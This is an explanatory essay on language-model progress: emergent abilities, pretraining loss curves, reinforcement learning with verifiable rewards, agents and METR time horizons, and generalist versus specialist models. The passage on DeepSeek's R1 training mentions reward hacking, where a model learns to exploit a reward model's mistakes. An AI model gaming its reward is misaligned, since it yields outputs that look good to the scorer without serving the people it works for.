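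Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and only a completely correct answer counts. A model that gets each token right half the time gets full marks on about 3 percent of questions. At 80 percent per token, it gets 33 percent, and at 95 percent it gets 77 percent. Steady improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the share of correct answers. In a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the reported jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing ways of marking. When the researchers gave partial credit, the curves for GPT-3's arithmetic became smooth.

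All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who uses a program to add up invoices needs the whole sum to be right. Some jumps also remain when tests give partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models score no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even with smooth measures.

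### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining loss had fallen since 2022. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly use what a model has learned by compressing a very large body of data. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. OpenAI measured the loss as log-perplexity, or average log loss, on a set of code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 percent.

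Pachocki linked these small differences to large changes in ability. GPT-4 was the first model that could use written step-by-step reasoning productively. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he said a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. He expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He stressed that none of these links between loss and ability was obvious beforehand.

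Pretraining loss fell unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

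Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He released Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

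| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The best predictor of the four, GPT-4.5, is less capable than o1 and o3, which had extensive training in reasoning. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, although their losses were almost the same.

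OpenAI attributes the fast fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation of its research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would fit OpenAI's explanation, and it would mean that the fast fall was a period of catching up that may not last. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. He doubts this himself but notes that OpenAI's test set is small, and that its models changed how they split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token.

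In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the curve as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains, though he would like to see the losses plotted against computing power. Without that plot, the curve can't be used to test a scaling law, since a model might predict better because it is larger, has better data or is trained more efficiently. The figures do show that the original method still had room to improve eight years after GPT-1. How much room remains is unknown because nobody knows how much of the test data is inherently unpredictable, according to Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*.

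### Text compared with the alternatives

Text was plentiful and compact. Video is plentiful too, but most of it is detail that no one needs to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. GPT-2's training text took up 40 gigabytes, about as much as three and a half minutes of uncompressed high-definition video. For the same amount of computation, a network could therefore learn far more human knowledge from text than from video. Robots have to collect their data in real time. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, an online magazine about AI, reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. A simulator can produce unlimited data, but only about the world its programmers built.

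Text also gives a network a correct answer to learn from at every token. Video does the same at every frame, but frames contain so much detail that the network can use most of its capacity on texture. Games vary in how often they give feedback. AlphaZero's search gave it a target for every move, in addition to the final result. A robot learning by trial and error may get only one signal after several seconds of movement, and it may break something.

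Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss fell predictably with more computing power for images and video, as it did for text. But lower loss had a more obvious use in text, where it soon produced better answers and code. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts make it easier to justify spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run. Robotics had no comparable curve because each laboratory collected small amounts of data on its own machines.

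People can describe almost any task in words, and this seems to be the hardest advantage of language models to match. A network that predicts video has no built-in way to receive the instruction "find the mistake in this contract", and a Dota 2 network can receive only game data. Other approaches have since added language models to gain this advantage. McGrew says in the same interview that language models now let people describe tasks to robots much more easily and, combined with good vision systems, provide a head start on general tasks.

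Revenue came too late to explain why OpenAI built GPT-1 or GPT-2, but it helps explain why the laboratories stayed with language. OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3 in 2020. Customers wrote their own prompts, so OpenAI didn't have to build a separate product for each one. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Self-driving cars, by contrast, needed years of testing before they could carry paying passengers, and game-playing agents had hardly any customers. Still, investors are paying for much of the work on language models. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

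### The other laboratories

Anthropic inherited OpenAI's bet on language models, since Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Brown and several other GPT-3 researchers left OpenAI to start it or joined soon afterwards. DeepMind turned to language models more slowly. Its founders had expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn in games and simulated worlds, and its language models Gopher and Chinchilla were one line of research among many. After ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in April 2023 and had the combined laboratory build Gemini, which it released that December.

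While Gemini was in training, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said it would combine the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. He has also said he was surprised by how much language models could learn about the world from text alone. DeepMind kept its interest in planning and simulation but now started with a model trained on a large amount of text instead of an agent with no prior knowledge. It trained Gemini from the beginning on images, sound and video as well as text.

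### Was the choice inevitable?

Fletcher and Khan warn against treating the current situation as inevitable. They look for "leverage nodes", small decisions with large later effects, and for dead ends that show what else might have happened. On their account, today's AI models also reflect companies' business models, the available infrastructure and interface choices. They stress that companies put the AI models into a form that millions of individuals could use.

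Different decisions at several points could plausibly have changed the outcome. Google published the transformer openly, and OpenAI built on it within a year. OpenAI kept to next-token prediction in 2018 although BERT had better scores. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out but did not release it to the public. The people who led the early scaling work at OpenAI later founded Anthropic, so the agreement between the two companies is not independent evidence that they were right.

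Google and DeepMind researchers were also building larger text models before ChatGPT, for their own reasons and with their own results. The text was already online, and chips were getting cheaper. If OpenAI had kept working on games, another group would probably have trained something like GPT-3 a few years later. It is easier to imagine the industry spreading its money across more approaches than to imagine nobody building such a model.

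That second possibility is close to Chollet's complaint. In 2024 he told Patel that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived the remark in October. Chollet argued that OpenAI had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about language models, which he called an off-ramp on the way to AGI, had drawn attention and money away from everything else.

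The evidence supports Chollet's claim about secrecy. Google had published the transformer in full, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training data from its report and took more than three years to release the model's loss. Later results count against his claim that language models are an off-ramp on the path to general intelligence. When he made it, GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of his ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Six months later, an early version of o3 solved 76 percent after some training on the public puzzles, and Chollet called the result an important step. Newer models have solved nearly all of them.

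Kaplan's figures make it harder to credit scaling alone for the progress of language models. GPT-4o and o3 had practically the same pretraining loss, so better text prediction can't explain the difference between them. The difference came from a new stage of training, and developing it took the kind of research that Chollet wanted more of. But that research started from a language model, and revenue and investment attracted by earlier language models helped pay for it.

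No other approach has had as much money, so it is impossible to know whether one would have got further with it. Sutskever, quoted in the magazine Transformer, calls 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and says the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but also describes researchers who have left the leading companies to work on world models and reinforcement learning. If one of their systems outperforms language models with far less computing power, Chollet's estimate of a lost decade will look much more plausible.

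## How does reinforcement learning turn a text predictor into a problem solver?

A pretrained language model writes likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation may be wrong or not an answer at all. Given an exam question, the model may write more questions, because exam papers usually continue that way. It may also repeat a common mistake, because its training data contains many people's mistakes. Pretraining scores the model's predictions one token at a time and never checks whether a finished solution works.

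Such a model is still a much better starting point for trial and error than earlier agents had. OpenAI's Universe agents, which pressed keys at random, had almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero could begin with random play because, when a program plays itself, one side often wins. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, could already solve 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for strong school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes this ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, which let the model write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

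### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is one that a program can check, such as a point for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests. DeepSeek used such rewards to train a model called R1-Zero directly from V3-Base.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, which differed because the model picks its tokens at random, according to their probabilities. Each attempt had to contain reasoning followed by an answer in a fixed format. A program checked the answers by comparing them with known ones for mathematics and by running the code on test cases for programming problems. The model was rewarded for correct answers and, separately, for keeping to the format, but nobody graded the reasoning.

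The training software then compared the attempts at the same question with one another. It gave each attempt a score called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The method limits how much one update can change the probabilities, and a small penalty discourages drift from a recent copy of the model.

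Comparing attempts at the same question corrects for difficulty. If only one of the eight attempts had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had been right, each correct attempt would have received only +0.38, because success on an easy question gives little information about how to improve. Older methods usually train a second network, often as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, which uses the group's average instead. This removes the need for the second network and so takes much less computing power.

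The feedback is crude because every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including tokens in pointless detours. Over many attempts, though, useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, each of which used 32 questions.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human contestant. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not given it examples of this behaviour in a separate training stage. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have already picked up some of this style of reasoning.

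R1-Zero was less impressive outside mathematics and code. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. On a test of instruction following, it met all the requirements in only 46.6 percent of the prompts. To make the final R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, further training on writing and other general tasks, and a second round of reinforcement learning. The instruction-following score rose to 83.3 percent, while the AIME score barely changed, at 79.8 percent.

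For general requests, this second round used a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the language model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is one reason progress was easier in mathematics than in writing, where no simple program can tell whether an essay is good.

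### More computation for each answer

OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with o1, but did not publish its training method in detail. It used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o solved about 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and when o1 worked longer on each problem, using more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

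Longer reasoning helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to give the product of 4,817 and 2,936 immediately, it has only a few steps to work it out. If it first writes down the partial products, it can use each one in the next step and check them for mistakes.

Developers can also use test-time compute for several independent attempts. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score to 83 percent, and doing the same with 16 attempts raised R1-Zero's to 86.7 percent. This method helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the right answer is rare, someone or something has to recognise it among the wrong ones. A program can do this for code with good tests, but usually not for business advice.

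### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

A model that solves a problem after reinforcement learning may have been able to solve it before, only rarely. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries.

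*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but reduced the share solved within 256 attempts. Training had apparently made the model favour a few successful approaches and abandon others that occasionally worked.

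Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning behind it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

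The group method helps explain this limit. When every attempt at a question fails, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limit by giving models worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of their ability before each round of reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher that wrote the solutions.

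An experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), provides better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something new. They taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the models could use this skill in new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps can in this way produce long chains of reasoning that the original model lacked.

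Some arithmetic helps reconcile the two views. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95 percent per step, it will succeed about one time in five. The model could already do each step, but before the practice it would almost never have completed the solution. Such practice doesn't help if the solution needs an idea that the model never produces. *Primitives and Paths* cites work by Qin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning mostly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew, while weak planning held them back on unfamiliar problems.

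Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and the leading laboratories spend far more on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues say that larger-scale training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

### Does practice in mathematics improve other work?

If reinforcement learning on mathematics improved only mathematics, laboratories would need separate training for every kind of work. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by copying correct solutions from a larger model.

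| Test (percent) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Copying solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Copying raised the mathematics score almost as much, but it made the model worse at programming and following instructions. Reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less, probably because the model was learning from its own attempts. However, both methods raised the planning score about sixfold, which suggests that the original model had failed partly because it didn't answer in the expected way. Some of the apparent transfer may come from correcting that.

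Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*. They used models that could already follow instructions, which makes this problem less likely. They compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had practised and fell by 3.19 points in others. One model trained for programming gained 30 points in that subject and lost 23 in others. Practising either mathematics or programming improved results in the other, but did not reliably improve answers about law, finance or medicine.

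Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems and hardly any programming. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5 to 82.9 percent. In open-ended conversation, another language model judged its answers better than the reference answers 29.9 percent of the time, up from 4.3 percent. A version trained on chat requests with a reward model reached 61.2 percent.

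The chat-trained version also scored 79.2 percent on a mathematics test, close to the 79.8 percent of the version trained on mathematics, even though it received no explicit feedback on whether mathematical answers were correct. Most of the gain therefore probably did not come from learning new mathematics. Reinforcement learning may have made the model better at using what it had learned in pretraining, although Yin and colleagues also suggest that the reward model may favour correct reasoning.

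Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that laboratories now add much of a model's breadth piece by piece. Pretraining on the public web gave models broad knowledge, but most of that text has already been used. To improve a model in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of relevant data, then clean and rewrite it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated websites for it to practise on. People need far less practice and still adapt to a wider range of tasks.

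Hu and colleagues' results for law and medicine support Ng's argument. But models trained on mathematics problems also improved at programming, which they had hardly practised, and this counts against the strongest form of his argument. GPT-1 needed separate training for each task, while GPT-3, which was pretrained on much more varied text, could pick up many tasks from a prompt. Reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks might have a similar effect, though the experiments so far are too small to show how wide that range would have to be.

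Ng accepts that models generalise to some extent, and he expects piecemeal improvements to keep driving rapid progress. These improvements all end up in a single model, so a user who needs both a spreadsheet and a letter doesn't care whether the two skills came from separate data sets. Training skills separately matters more when the user needs a new kind of job done that no laboratory has trained the model to do.

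### Tools and agents

A language model can only produce tokens, but software can treat some of those tokens as commands. If the model writes a search query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. The model then uses the results to produce another command or an answer. A system that repeats this cycle to pursue a goal is called an agent. With a calculator, a web browser or a computer's command line, a model can do exact arithmetic, look up recent facts, or edit and test a program.

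Tools also widen the range of tasks that reinforcement learning can train on. The original R1 could not use them, but its developers expected this to be easy to fix because environments for practising tool use are not hard to build. An agent can spend hundreds of steps repairing a program and get its reward at the end if the tests pass. But an agent that has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step will finish only about 37 percent of 100-step tasks, so noticing and correcting mistakes becomes very valuable on long tasks.

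*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studied reinforcement learning for agents that work through a computer's command line. The training mainly changed how agents chose and combined skills they already had, much as in the mathematics experiments. Training on a filtered set of about 3,500 practice environments produced larger gains than training on the full collection, by 106 percent on one test and 30 percent on another. This fits Ng's description of progress through careful work on data.

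### How long a task can a model complete?

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to finish a two-hour task.

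To estimate the horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model several times on every task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with an eight-hour horizon would be that reliable only up to two hours.

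| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 update. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, but the horizon still doubled about eight times in three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and the January update put it at 89 days since 2024. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning and tool use, and the ability to adapt after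 mistakes. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can reward all of these, though the horizons alone don't show how much of the growth came from it rather than from better pretraining.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and enough tasks it usually fails. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a few results and the assumed shape of the curve. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the central estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the task set nearly saturated. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did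 not consider them robust. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, follows METR's rule and leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours.

The measure works fairly well within the range that the tasks cover. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the time people need for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, although the relationship bends between about 2 and 30 minutes.

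However, its range is much narrower than that of human work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program could score every task in METR's original set, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A program can't score a long contract negotiation that way, and a model that can finish two days' worth of programming may fail at an afternoon of negotiating.

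## Do general models now outperform specialist systems?

Training a single network, DeepMind's Gato, on 604 tasks made it worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on those games. The language models of 2025 and 2026 are far larger, and they have overtaken specialist systems in some fields but remain far behind them in others.

### Mathematics competitions

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems, worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialist systems on the problems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for everything else. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning on 80 million problems. For very hard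 problems, it generated variants and trained on those alone before trying the original again.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal standard and one point below gold. But VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* notes that human experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), some solutions took up to three days. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

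A year later, language models did better. An experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Gemini each scored 35, exactly the gold threshold, after reading the problems in English and writing their proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI claimed that its model was not specific to the Olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the most impressive part of the result. Gemini had more help. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that DeepMind gave this version extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to draw on and some hints about Olympiad problems. Other models did much worse on the same problems: the best one in *MathArena* (2025), an independent test, scored slightly under 40 percent, compared with 83 percent for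 OpenAI's model and Gemini.

Two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, got full marks at the maths Olympiad in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The investor Deedy Das announced perfect scores for four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those scores are less certain because the organisers graded only the two Chinese entries and AI agents based on Claude marked the rest, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). In tests by Cline, which makes a coding assistant, a small open model called Qwen 3.6 35B A3B matched the median human score of 16 for only 23 cents.

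AlphaProof's method still has one advantage, which is that a computer can check its proofs because they are in Lean. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the proof is correct, and the only thing left to check is whether the formal statement matches the original problem. With a prose proof, someone competent has to read every line. The difference hardly matters in a contest with official graders, but it would matter a great deal for a 200-page proof. However, language models can also write Lean, so this is an argument for formal checking more than for specialist systems.

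### Medicine and finance

In early 2023 it seemed plausible that a field with its own vocabulary would need its own language model. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on text that was about half financial. Google adapted its general PaLM 2 model to medicine as Med-PaLM 2, which correctly answered 86.5 percent of the questions in MedQA, a test modeled on American medical licensing exams.

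GPT-4, which OpenAI had not adapted to finance or medicine, overtook the specialist systems in both fields within the year. When Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested it on questions that require arithmetic with figures from company reports, it got 76 percent right, compared with 43 percent for BloombergGPT, although BloombergGPT stayed slightly ahead at picking out names in financial documents. In medicine, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2 percent by prompting alone. The software added similar solved questions to each prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them. It then asked GPT-4 the question several times with the answer options in different orders and took the most common answer.

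*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found the opposite with hospital records. Clinical models with only 345 million parameters, trained further on a limited number of labelled examples, substantially outperformed larger general models that were only prompted. A likely reason is that the general models were trained on plenty of web text written in the same textbook prose as exam questions, but on very few doctors' notes. Those notes are full of abbreviations, and hospitals don't publish them.

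More recent results show the same division. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGemma, which Google made by further training its small general model Gemma 3 on medical images and text. The paper compares MedGemma with much larger general models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test (percent) | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
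|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions (MedQA) | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder specialist questions (MedXpertQA, text) | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Skin photographs | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 49.9 | 37.0 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Retina photographs | 75.3 | 27.7 |

The X-ray figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The other figures are accuracy. The text scores come from a text-only version of MedGemma. Google trained MedGemma on images from the same collections as the skin, tissue and retina tests, which gave it a large advantage on those tests. MedGemma still scored higher on the X-ray test, whose collection was not in its training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than a year old, so newer general models may have closed some of these gaps.

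Medically tuned models have not kept up with the best general models on written questions. On *LiveClin* (2026), a test built from recent cases to avoid leaked answers, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored highest among the models, though experienced clinicians still did better. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The study warns against concluding that medical tuning doesn't work, because the medical models were also older, smaller or built on weaker models. The same caution applies to GPT-4's wins over medical models in 2023. A fair test of tuning compares a model with its own untuned version, and MedGemma clearly beats its untuned version, Gemma 3, which scored 74.9 percent on MedQA.

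However, doctors don't usually choose between bare models. Many American physicians use OpenEvidence, a language model product that answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. Two studies in June 2026 disagreed about whether it beats general models. In one, described by Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and a similar product from UpToDate with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on two public benchmarks and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, where three doctors rated each answer. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, but Oermann stands by the study. The company said that the general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training, and that the researchers had a conflict of interest because they had asked for access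 to its system to build a competing product.

The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialties. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. This result also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only about 1 percent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter of the two 83 percent of the time.

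Both studies may be right, because each took its real questions from the kind of service that it found performed better. The NYU questions came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations, and Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds of system, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each set of questions favours the system it came from. This doesn't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, though its lead in accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

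### Chess

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings gives the score that player A can expect against player B, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 chess games, and none beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human amateurs rated around 1,100. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The chess engine Stockfish has passed 3,700, according to a headline on Chessdom. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point in eleven games. The ratings of Stockfish and Maia come from different pools of players, but if they were comparable, Maia could expect one point in about three million games against Stockfish.

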